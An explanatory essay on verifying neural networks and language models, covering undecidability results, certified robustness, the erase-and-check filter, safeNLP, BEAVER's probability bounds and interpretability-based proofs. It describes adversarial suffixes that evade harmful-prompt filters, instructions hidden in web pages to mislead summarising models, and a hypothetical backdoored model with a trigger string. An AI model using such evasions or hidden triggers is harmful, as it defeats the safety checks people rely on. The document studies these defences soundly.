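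The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles are laid in a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Rules fix the first tile, the last tile and which tiles may be neighbours. No program can decide, for every set of rules, whether some triangle obeys them. The triangle can be written as text, row by row, with one token per tile. If the rows are numbered from 0, the tile below position k in row i is at position k + i + 1, and an attention head can look it up. A four-layer encoder can check the whole triangle. The first two layers compute each token's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. This encoder outputs 1 only for valid triangles, so a program that could decide whether such an encoder ever outputs 1 could also decide whether a valid triangle exists.

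Real models have a maximum length, which makes the problem decidable but not easy. Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete if the size of the problem's description grows in proportion to the maximum length. If the limit is written as an ordinary number, such as 128,000 tokens, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" answer can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no fast general algorithm.

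Rounding every number to a fixed number of bits also makes the problem decidable, even without a length limit. Such an encoder can't distinguish between all very long texts, so if it accepts any text, it also accepts one of at most exponential length. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with arbitrary positional encodings. These hardness proofs assume attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proofs extend to softmax attention, which language models normally use.

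*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an example of a program that a transformer can run on texts made of six symbols. The program accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a hash sign after each number and restrictions on which letters can follow which. Each accepted text has 96 symbols. At most 512 of the roughly 5 × 10^74 texts of that length are accepted, so the probability that a random one is accepted is at most about 10^-72. For larger transformers of this type, the length of the shortest accepted text can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size, and deciding whether any accepted text exists is complete for EXPSPACE, a class that contains NEXPTIME.

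These are worst-case results, and a trained model may be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks were. But nobody has verified a large language model over all its inputs, so researchers have worked with smaller regions.

### Swapping words

The first certificates for text used interval bound propagation, a method adapted from image classifiers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, trace them to two papers from 2019. In one, Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against word substitutions. They list the permitted substitutes for each word, take a box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its substitutes, and propagate the boxes through the network. If a 20-word review has eight substitutes for every word, it has 9^20 versions, or about 10^19, and one calculation covers them all. In the other paper, Huang and colleagues used the convex hull,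 the smallest convex shape around a set of points, which fits more tightly than a box.

Such a certificate guarantees that no combination of the listed swaps changes the predicted class. It doesn't cover substitutes that aren't on the list, added words or changes in word order. A swap can also change the correct class. Jia and colleagues found, for example, that replacing "good" with "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

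Later methods extended the idea to other changes and other networks. Welbl and colleagues verified that a model doesn't become more confident when words are deleted from its input. For a 20-word input, this covers about a million possible deletions. Others certified small transformers with zonotopes, and ZonoGPT is a recent attempt to scale up this approach. The regions can be tiny. For example, the GPT-2 certificates described earlier allow changes of up to 0.002 in the embeddings, which is probably too small to turn any ordinary token into another. If so, each region covers only one text, even though it contains infinitely many points.

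### Deleting tokens

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, works on whole tokens instead. It protects a filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P so that the filter misses it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 texts. One of them is P itself, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check also rejects P with any ending of up to 20 tokens.

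There are 10^100 possible endings of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter are enough to handle whichever one the attacker chooses. The argument doesn't require bounds on neurons, so it works for a filter of any size. But if P has 80 tokens, the certificate covers only one in 10^400 of the possible 100-token prompts.

The number of filter runs depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt, checking for a block of up to 20 added tokens in any one place takes 1,811 runs, while checking for up to five tokens scattered anywhere takes about 79 million. More runs also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the program with 21 checks may reject up to 21% of harmless prompts.

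The guarantee also applies only if the filter already catches the original prompt, P. If the attacker rewords P and the filter misses the new version, the deletions may not help. The share of harmful prompts that the filter catches has to be estimated from a sample, and Wadhwa and colleagues classify this line of work as statistical certification.

### Boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark comes from the study by Casadio and colleagues, who asked how many new sentences a verified region contains. Half of the robot set's 6,800 sentences ask, more or less clearly, whether the user is talking to a robot, a question some laws require chatbots to answer honestly. The medical set has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others. The Sentence-BERT model has 22 million parameters. Each classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence and has 128 hidden neurons. Both classifiers were right on about 94%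 of test sentences.

Each box encloses a sentence and its variants. The researchers made some variants with simple rules that alter letters or words, and others with Polyjuice, a program that rewrites whole sentences. They rotated the axes to make the boxes fit better. For comparison, they tried a fixed-size cube around each sentence and one box around all the sentences of a class.

They then made 144,500 more variants of the robot questions and 11,209 more of the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. An earlier version of the paper, *NLP Verification* (2024), gives the full results. The table lists the highest share of boxes that any combination of training method and verifier proved.

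| Region | Robot questions: boxes proved | New variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 18.46% | 38.47% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 45.12% | 47.67% | 88.41% | 28.74% |
| Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 98.22% | 1.95% | 99.60% | 0.09% |

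The smallest cubes can almost always be verified, but they contain very few new variants, only ten of 11,209 for the medical questions. The 99.60% figure alone would make the classifier look nearly perfect. Boxes around variants are clearly the best compromise between provability and coverage, but they still exclude more than half of the new robot questions and 71% of the medical ones.

Even these figures overstate the coverage, because they count variants in all the boxes, including boxes that no verifier proved. The new variants also come from the same sentences as the boxes and much the same rules, while real users will word their questions in ways that none of these rules produce.

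The share of boxes that could be proved depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. Training it on the worst points that an attack could find inside the boxes raised the share of medical boxes that Marabou proved from 61.57% to 82.24%. Only adding the rewritten sentences to the training data lowered that share from 61.57% to 38.22%. A different verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the medical boxes for the classifier trained on the attack's points.

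### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between points and sentences the embedding gap. Suppose, in one dimension, that two versions of a question have embeddings 0.1 and 0.3, so the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3. A third version at 0.35 lies outside the box, although it means the same thing. A sentence with a different meaning may lie inside it, at 0.2. Most of the numbers in the box are not the embedding of any sentence.

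Verification is harder than it needs to be because a box in the embedding space includes points that no sentence maps to. If the classifier fails only at such a point, the verifier correctly reports a counterexample, but no user could trigger it. So when the verifier cannot prove a box, that is not evidence that the classifier fails in use. It is hard to check which sentences a box contains, because there is no way to map a point back to a sentence.

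A correct proof can be misleading if the verified box contains sentences that belong to different classes. One of the robot questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Asked to rephrase it, the chatbot Vicuna produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which isn't about robots. If both lie in one verified box, the classifier provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. When Casadio and colleagues looked for variants of sentences from the opposite class, they found them in at most 0.09% of the boxes, or about three in 3,400. That is reassuring, but they could search only among variants of sentences they already had. Two people who checked a sample of the rule-based variants judged that 88% and 85% still belonged to the original class, and they often disagreed about which ones.

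Missing sentences matter most for rare failures, and a rough calculation shows why boxes miss so many. Draw a box around m variants and take one more variant from the same source. In any one dimension, the new value is the lowest or highest of the m + 1 values with probability 2/(m + 1), and then it falls outside. Over 30 dimensions,

P(outside) ≤ 60/(m + 1),

and the two sides are nearly equal if the dimensions are independent and m is large. With seven sentences per box, the new one would land inside only about once in 5,600 tries. The real boxes do much better, because the dimensions aren't independent and a variant can land in a neighbouring sentence's box. But to bring this limit down to one in a billion, a box needs 60 billion variants. Building the region from examples brings back the very numbers that made testing impractical.

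### Prompts far from every known prompt

Suppose a developer has a million known prompts of 100 tokens and proves that the model is safe on every prompt that differs from one of them in at most ten tokens. This is far more than anyone has proved for a large model. The verified region contains up to about 10^69 prompts, or one in 10^431 of all possible 100-token prompts.

The right measure of coverage is q, the share of prompts in use that fall outside the region, not the fraction of the input space that the region fills. People don't type random tokens, and their prompts resemble one another, so a small region can contain many of them. The boxes around robot questions fill only about 6 × 10^-23 of the volume that the whole dataset spans, but they contain nearly half of the new variants.

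The proof places no constraint on what the model does with prompts outside the verified region. Suppose an altered version of the model has an extra component that detects one particular string of 20 tokens and then produces a catastrophic answer. If no text in the region contains the string, the two models behave identically there, and every proof about the original's behaviour in the region also holds for the altered version. The proofs therefore give no reason to believe the developer has the safe model rather than the altered one. Testing won't settle this either, because a random 100-token prompt has a probability of only about 10^-98 of containing the string.

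The developer can conclude only that the failure rate is at most q, and showing that q is below one in a billion would again require sampling three billion prompts. In the safeNLP study, q was above one half even for variants of the sentences that the boxes surround.

Failures may also be more common outside the region than inside. Developers test and train their models on the prompts they know about, so they will probably find and correct many of the failures there. The remaining failures are more likely to involve prompts that nobody thought of. This pattern is expected, not proven, and can have exceptions. Zhou and colleagues, for example, planted counterexamples very close to ordinary inputs, and strong attacks missed them. A proof around known prompts would rule out failures of that kind, as well as successful attacks that make small changes to a familiar request, but it can't support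 a claim about all use of the model.

### Could a larger region help?

Verifying a larger region did not work in the safeNLP study, where no network passed for the one big box, however it was trained. Loose bounds are only part of the reason. The researchers had shrunk the box until it contained no sentence of the opposite class from their data, but variants of those sentences could remain inside. A classifier that labels such a variant correctly violates the specification, which requires every point in the box to get the other label. A better verifier would then find a counterexample instead of a proof.

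This problem only affects properties that require the same answer throughout a region. The property "never explain how to make a nerve agent" should hold for every prompt, so enlarging the region doesn't make it false. But verifying it would require an oracle that decides whether an answer violates it, and useful bounds on a model with billions of parameters over prompts that have nothing in common. Existing methods are far from being able to do this.

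### Accepting only verified inputs

A second reply is to keep the region small and reject every input outside it. This works, and it's the right choice for some products. A pharmacy's chatbot might offer a menu of 50 questions about each of 2,000 medicines, which makes 100,000 possible prompts, and the developer can examine them one at a time. Adding a field for any whole-number dose up to 1,000 milligrams raises the total to 100 million, which is still manageable. The region then contains every input the model receives, because the software accepts no others.

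A single free-text field undoes this, because a 20-letter name has about 2 × 10^28 possible values, and a "describe your symptoms" field has far more. The developer could reject any description whose embedding lies outside the verified boxes, but boxes like those in the safeNLP study would exclude most users' descriptions. Most people use a language model because it accepts whatever they write, so strict input checks remove much of its value.

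The check also has to stay in place. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its filters. Users can then give it any input they choose.

### Verifying a small filter instead

Casadio and colleagues accept that verifiers may never scale to language models. They say the verifier α,β-CROWN can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, while BERT, a small language model by current standards, has 110 million. They propose verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of the large model. If the classifier labels a question as medical, the system sends the question to a program with fixed, carefully written answers.

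This makes the first condition much easier to meet, since verifiers can handle the classifier. But the proof covers only the classifier, which has roughly 4,000 parameters, and not the 22-million-parameter model that turns sentences into embeddings. It guarantees that the classifier flags any sentence whose embedding lies in a verified box. A few lines of ordinary code could replace the classifier and give the same guarantee without a verifier, by flagging every sentence inside the boxes. The classifier is useful mainly for sentences outside the boxes, where the proof doesn't apply.

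Outside the verified boxes, the filter has only its measured accuracy. On altered test sentences, training on the boxes raised the share of robot questions it caught from 71.86% to 94.66%, and of medical questions from 89.64% to 95.17%, but nearly a fifth of the sentences it then flagged as robot questions were something else. Casadio and colleagues reasonably prefer false alarms to missed questions. The filter also easily beat Vicuna, which they instructed to give a fixed reply to such questions and which caught 58% of robot questions and 70% of medical questions on the unaltered test sentences. Vicuna dates from 2023, and current models would surely do better. The filter still missed about one in twenty of the altered medical questions, which is far above a failure rate of one in a billion.

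A developer who filtered the model's answers would have to recognise every dangerous answer instead of every dangerous question, which is the same problem because answers are also text.

### Inputs that grow during use

In a conversation, a language model's input normally includes all the earlier messages and the model's own answers, as well as the user's latest message. After ten messages of 100 tokens, each with an answer of 300, the input has 4,000 tokens and 10^20,000 possible values. A proof about opening messages doesn't cover later ones. To cover those, the region would also have to include the model's own random answers, which the developer can't fix in advance.

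Documents and tools add other people's text to a model's input. A model that summarises web pages, for example, may read instructions that an author hid in a page to mislead it. Erase-and-check could in principle look for such a passage, but it would need about 9.5 million runs of the filter to check for one block of up to 1,000 tokens anywhere in a 10,000-token page.

An agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, also influences its own input, because it chooses search terms and then reads the results. If each result falls outside the verified region with probability q, a task with 1,000 results has a probability of up to 1,000q of leaving the region. Keeping that below one in a billion requires q to be below 10^-12, and showing this by sampling would take three trillion results with none outside the region. The samples would also go out of date as the web changed and as the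 agent learned to search differently.

Closed-loop verification of an agent would need a model of users, websites and other programs. Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability of bad answers to one prompt at a time, but they cite work that certifies whole conversations and agents' choices of tools. Those certificates are statistical, so they hold only for the distribution of conversations or tools that the researchers sampled.

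## Bounding the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer

Even for a fixed prompt, a language model's answer is usually random. At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

T is the temperature. Setting T to 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and lowering it makes likely tokens more likely. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. If each token of a 20-token answer has a probability of at least one in a million, the answer has a probability of at least 10^-120.

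A model that samples this way can produce any text that fits within its length limit, including harmful answers. The claim that it never gives a harmful answer is therefore false, and a verifier can only try to prove that the probability of one is small.

Some ways of choosing tokens give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, gives zero probability to low-scoring tokens. Any answer that needs a discarded token is then impossible. But if 20 tokens remain at each step, there are still 20^32, or about 4 × 10^41, possible answers of 32 tokens, and any of them could be harmful.

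Greedy decoding goes further and always takes the most likely token. Each prompt then has one answer, which a developer can check by generating it once, and rare failures can come only from rare prompts. But anyone who runs a published model can switch to sampling. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) studied a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing processes and had scored 100% on its test set. They measured how much probability the model still gave to outputs that break the task's constraints. Sampling can produce such outputs even when greedy decoding does not.

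### Generated text as a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is the text so far, and each possible next token leads to a new state. The central quantity is reachability, which *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines as the probability that the chain eventually reaches a state with a given property, such as being harmful.

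The full chain is far too large to build. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step, until these cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single final state, where the analysis stops. Gross and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the opening "The player won because" and followed the possible continuations for five tokens, aiming to cover 80% of the probability at each step with at most 15 tokens. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%.

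That figure is exact for the shortened chain but only a lower limit for the model itself, because the discarded tokens could lead to male terms too. With a smaller model and two tokens of text, increasing the maximum from nine tokens per step to 32,000 raised the result from 0.4% to 0.5%. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, only about a third is left after five steps, so a result of zero doesn't prove that harm is impossible or even unlikely.

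### How BEAVER computes its bounds

BEAVER, a verifier built by Wadhwa and colleagues, accounts for the probability of answers it has not examined. It takes a model, one prompt and an oracle, and builds a tree of possible answers in which each branch adds a token. It then repeats two steps.

1. Pick the unresolved answer with the highest probability.
2. If that answer is unfinished, run the model once and add a branch for every possible next token. If it is finished, apply the oracle and record it as accepted or rejected.

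At any moment, the probability P of an acceptable answer satisfies

P(accepted so far) ≤ P ≤ 1 − P(rejected so far),

and the gap between the two limits is the probability of everything unresolved. Boetius and colleagues keep the same accounts for boxes of inputs. BEAVER stops when no single unresolved answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

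In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens: "stop", "go" and an end token. The oracle rejects any answer that contains "go", and the tolerance is 0.08. The first token is "stop" with probability 0.7, "go" with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After "stop", the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, in the same order, and after "go" they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

| Answer picked | Probability | What BEAVER does | Limits on P |
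|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1.00 | Adds "stop" 0.70, "go" 0.20, empty answer 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| "stop", unfinished | 0.70 | Adds "stop" finished 0.56, "stop stop" 0.07, "stop go" 0.07 | 0 to 1 |
| "stop", finished | 0.56 | Accepts | 0.56 to 1 |
| "go", unfinished | 0.20 | Adds "go" finished 0.18, "go stop" 0.01, "go go" 0.01 | 0.56 to 1 |
| "go", finished | 0.18 | Rejects | 0.56 to 0.82 |
| Empty answer | 0.10 | Accepts | 0.66 to 0.82 |

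With three runs of the model, BEAVER proves that the probability of a forbidden answer is between 18% and 34%. An answer that contains "go" stays forbidden however it continues, so BEAVER could reject it as soon as the word appears. It would then need only two runs to prove that the probability is between 27% and 34%.

Expanding the most likely unfinished answer first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest expansions. An answer never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so every unfinished answer with a probability above the tolerance extends only answers that are also above it. Any verifier of this kind has to expand all of these answers, and BEAVER expands only these.

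A real model's vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens. In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues kept at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step, covering up to 99% of the probability. They counted the rest as unresolved, so the limits stayed valid. BEAVER works on models thousands of times larger than ordinary verifiers can handle because it needs only the model's next-token probabilities and doesn't have to bound the values of its neurons.

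### Five models and 300 prompts per task

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The possible failures were leaking an email address from the archive of the energy company Enron, completing a program with insecure code, and continuing a sentence in a toxic way. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke these failures. Answers could have at most 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the others.

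They call a prompt "risky" if BEAVER proves that P is below 0.9, "safe" if it proves that P is at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise. These are the results for toxicity, with the limits averaged over all 300 prompts.

| Model | Limits on P | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
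| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, with 32 running at once. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did, using less than a quarter as many model runs. On code it certified 1.2 times as many, and on the short email answers the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts.

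The sampling verifier in this comparison also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could only add up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. If a prompt gave a toxic answer at most 10% of the time, the chance of getting five toxic answers in five draws would be at most one in 100,000. For most of Gemma's prompts, a few draws would probably have been convincing enough.

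The limits are also slightly less certain than the word "proof" suggests. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities.

### How far this is from one in a million

A prompt that counts as safe here may still produce a forbidden answer 10% of the time. The threshold can be stricter, but to prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to bring the unresolved probability below one in a million as well. For Qwen3-4B, the unresolved probability averages 0.224 on toxicity and about 0.004 even in the email task, where the answers are short and predictable.

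A smaller tolerance helps only slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B with a larger budget and recorded the average gap at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Gap, code | Model runs, code | Gap, toxicity | Model runs, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 10^-3 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 10^-4 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

On code, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took about five times as many runs and closed a little over a third of the gap. If that pattern continued, reducing the gap to one in a million would take roughly 10^22 runs for a single prompt. This extrapolation is crude, but only an error of many orders of magnitude would change the conclusion.

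The tolerance applies to each answer separately, and many unlikely answers can add up to a large probability. A model that always refuses, but chooses between two equally likely words at each of 32 steps, would have 4.3 billion possible refusals, each with a probability of about 2 × 10^-10. BEAVER would have to go through nearly all of them to prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million. A tester could support the same claim with 95% confidence by sampling three million answers and finding none harmful. With 500 steps, there would be about 3 × 10^150 possible refusals, but the tester would still need only three million samples.

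A milder form of this happened with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains and applied BEAVER only to the answers that followed. The model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 chains, but BEAVER certified the answer safe after only one of them, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

Ordinary branch and bound avoids this kind of explosion by settling a whole case with one bound. BEAVER cannot do this for an unfinished answer that could still turn out harmful or harmless, so it has to allow for both. To do better, it would need to bound the harm in all continuations at once, which brings back the problem of bounding the network itself over an enormous set of texts.

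Restricting the model's choices is more practical. With a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and at most 20 candidate tokens per step, Qwen3-4B's average gap between the upper and lower bounds on toxicity fell from 0.224 to 0.036. The proof covers only a system that uses those settings. Greedy decoding closed the gap completely, and the model's single answer was toxic for 31 of the 300 prompts.

### Proving that a model is unsafe

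Nazeri and colleagues' program searches the same kind of tree for harmful answers only, using the network's internal activity to guess which branches are likely to lead to them. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, and the total is a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Bad guesses can leave this limit far below the true probability, but it remains valid because unexplored branches can only add to the total.

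A lower bound on this probability can prove that a very rare failure exists. For one dangerous question to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, a search limited to about a thousand tokens proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10^-7. If people asked that question a billion times, they would get a harmful answer at least 400 times on average. Sampling with the same token limit found no harmful answers and showed only that the probability was below 5.2%, with 95% confidence. Every token in the harmful answers the search found was among the ten most likely at its step, so restricting the model to the ten most likely tokens would not have prevented those answers.

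At a temperature of 0.2, the proven lower limit for the same question was about 4 × 10^-19, and in another experiment it was as low as 4 × 10^-34. Such small values are not evidence of safety, because the true probability could be much higher if the search missed the most common harmful answers. A lower limit cannot certify that a model is safe, however long the search runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, the search certified 20 of the 50 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47. But a prompt counted as risky only if the probability of a harmful answer exceeded 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

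*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of rare harmful answers by importance sampling, which draws answers from unsafe versions of the model, where harm is common. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to give it. This takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but the estimate can be too low if the unsafe versions rarely give some harmful answer that the original model gives.

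### A limit that holds for every prompt

Each of these results covers a single prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose bounds hold for every prompt. The system adds a small guide model that is trained only on texts about the permitted topic and does not take the prompt as input.

The main model L proposes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x. The system accepts it only if

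L(y given x) ≤ 2^(cN) · G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y and c sets how strict the test is. If it rejects R proposals in a row, it declines to answer. The chance of proposing y in R tries is at most R times L(y given x), so the chance that the system gives the answer y is at most

R · 2^(cN) · G(y).

This limit on an answer's probability doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by rewording the request. In three experiments, including one with a medical assistant, the limit was below 10^-10 for 95% of the off-topic sample answers.

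But each of those limits applies to only one exact text. If there are 10^10 forbidden answers and each has a limit of 10^-10, the limits add up to 1 and rule out nothing. Emde and colleagues say that the sum over all forbidden answers is intractable, so they use the largest limit in a finite set of examples. They suggest that a limit near 10^-9 could keep a system that gets ten requests a second to about one forbidden answer a year, but this holds only if 10^-9 bounds the total probability of all forbidden answers.

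The guarantee also makes the system less useful. On a medical benchmark, its score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10^-5, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^-10. The guide captures little of a text's meaning and often fails to distinguish a statement from its opposite. It can keep a medical chatbot from helping with tax fraud, but it may not reliably distinguish a fatal dose from a correct one.

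### From one prompt to many

To generalize beyond the prompts they tested, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts per task as random draws from a larger set. They count how many BEAVER certifies as risky and compute a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the larger set. For each of the five models, they find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts in that set are risky.

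In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing such sets of prompts. The user draws a graph, for example one that links related questions, and the program turns random paths through it into conversations. They combined this with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial set of prompts. They consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed models, because the input space is so large that some failures are inevitable.

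Such certificates are good at showing that failures are common. For a claim that they are rare, suppose BEAVER proves that harm is at most h on all but a fraction q of prompts. Then

P(harm) ≤ q + h.

If the verifier certified all 300 sampled prompts as safe, the 3/n rule would put q, the share of prompts it can't certify, below 1%. If h, the chance of a harmful answer allowed for a certified prompt, is 10%, the overall bound on harm would be 11%. A bound near one in a billion would need about three billion sampled prompts, and checking them at BEAVER's average of 4.2 seconds per prompt on toxicity would take 400 years. Each prompt would also need a proof that its chance of a harmful answer is below one in a billion, which is infeasible even for one prompt. The result would hold only for the distribution the prompts were sampled from.

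### What the oracle lets through

A bound on what the oracle rejects doesn't count the harmful answers it wrongly accepts. In the email task, the oracle checks for 3,294 known addresses, so a leaked phone number passes. In the code task, it applies 64 rules for insecure patterns, so code with a flaw that matches none of them counts as secure.

The toxicity oracle is Detoxify, a trained classifier that rejects an answer if its score reaches 0.5 at any point. This threshold defines which answers count as toxic, so the number of risky prompts depends on it. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

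An oracle can also reject harmless answers. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used oracles based on lists of three words or phrases. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the oracle counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three software tools, even if the answer opened with a warning that hacking is illegal. They also assume that once an answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Such an oracle might reject "Some people double the dose", although the next words could be "and it kills them", which would make the sentence a warning.

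The length limit can also cause the opposite error. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches 32 tokens as finished, so it misses any harm that appears later. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, where answers could run to 128 tokens, the model began with several sentences about how serious a crime bank robbery is and then described how robbers do it. An oracle given only the first 32 tokens would have received only the warning.

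## Whether understanding a network makes proofs about it feasible

BEAVER uses only a model's output probabilities, and most other verifiers use the weights without interpreting them. But a line of algebra was enough to find the braking network's flaw among a billion on/off patterns, because the network just adds up nonnegative terms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations like this by working out from a trained network's weights how it computes its answers, and a good explanation might lead to a much shorter proof.

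### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, it should output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, and on average the transformers get 99.92% of them right.

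They do it by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47.

The aim was to prove a lower limit on the accuracy, which also gives an upper limit on the failure rate for random inputs. Each proof combines a program that computes a limit from the weights with a general argument that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the limit will be too low but still valid.

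The longest proof simply runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Leave aside the order of the numbers, and let aᵢ be the attention that the i-th number gets. For a wrong answer w, let mᵢ(w) be how strongly that number favours w over the right answer, including a small direct contribution from the last number. The network avoids w if

a₁m₁(w) + a₂m₂(w) + a₃m₃(w) + a₄m₄(w) < 0.

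In the input 50, 10, 30, 20, replacing both middle numbers with whichever has the larger term can't lower the sum. So if the network is right on 50, 10, 10, 20 and on 50, 30, 30, 20, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, while allowing for the worst order.

Still shorter proofs never consider three numbers together. They find the worst case for separate parts of the calculation and add the results.

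| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Proven limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Worst cases of separate parts | 2^21 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The refinement in the last two rows reduces the error that comes from bounding parts of the calculation separately. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10, much like the error in interval bounds when terms share an input. Gross and colleagues removed most of this error by moving the average effect of y from the second part to the first before taking the worst cases.

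Because it uses an understanding of the network, the second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and this ratio grows quickly with input length. For lists of ten numbers, the formulas for the operation counts give about 2 × 10^25 for checking every list and about 2 × 10^8 for the second proof.

For rare failures, though, the shorter proof is a poor substitute. It shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.69%, which is about sixty times the true rate. A tester who tried 10,000 random inputs would typically see eight failures and could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.15%. A graphics processor can also run the full 2^47 operations in seconds, so the shorter proof is unnecessary for a network this small.

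### How small errors add up

The limits get looser because an explanation never covers everything a network does. The transformers' attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one simple pattern in the product, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof was useless.

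For example, suppose a layer adds 10,000 small errors, each either 0.001 or −0.001. If their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for all of them being the same, which gives 10, or 100 times the typical total. If the same thing happens in three successive layers, the worst case can be a million times the typical one.

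To do better, a proof must show that the errors don't line up, and there may be no short reason why they don't. Multiplying the matrices in full can show whether they do, but the explanation of the network was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have this problem. Their transformers also lack the layers of neurons that language models have between attention steps.

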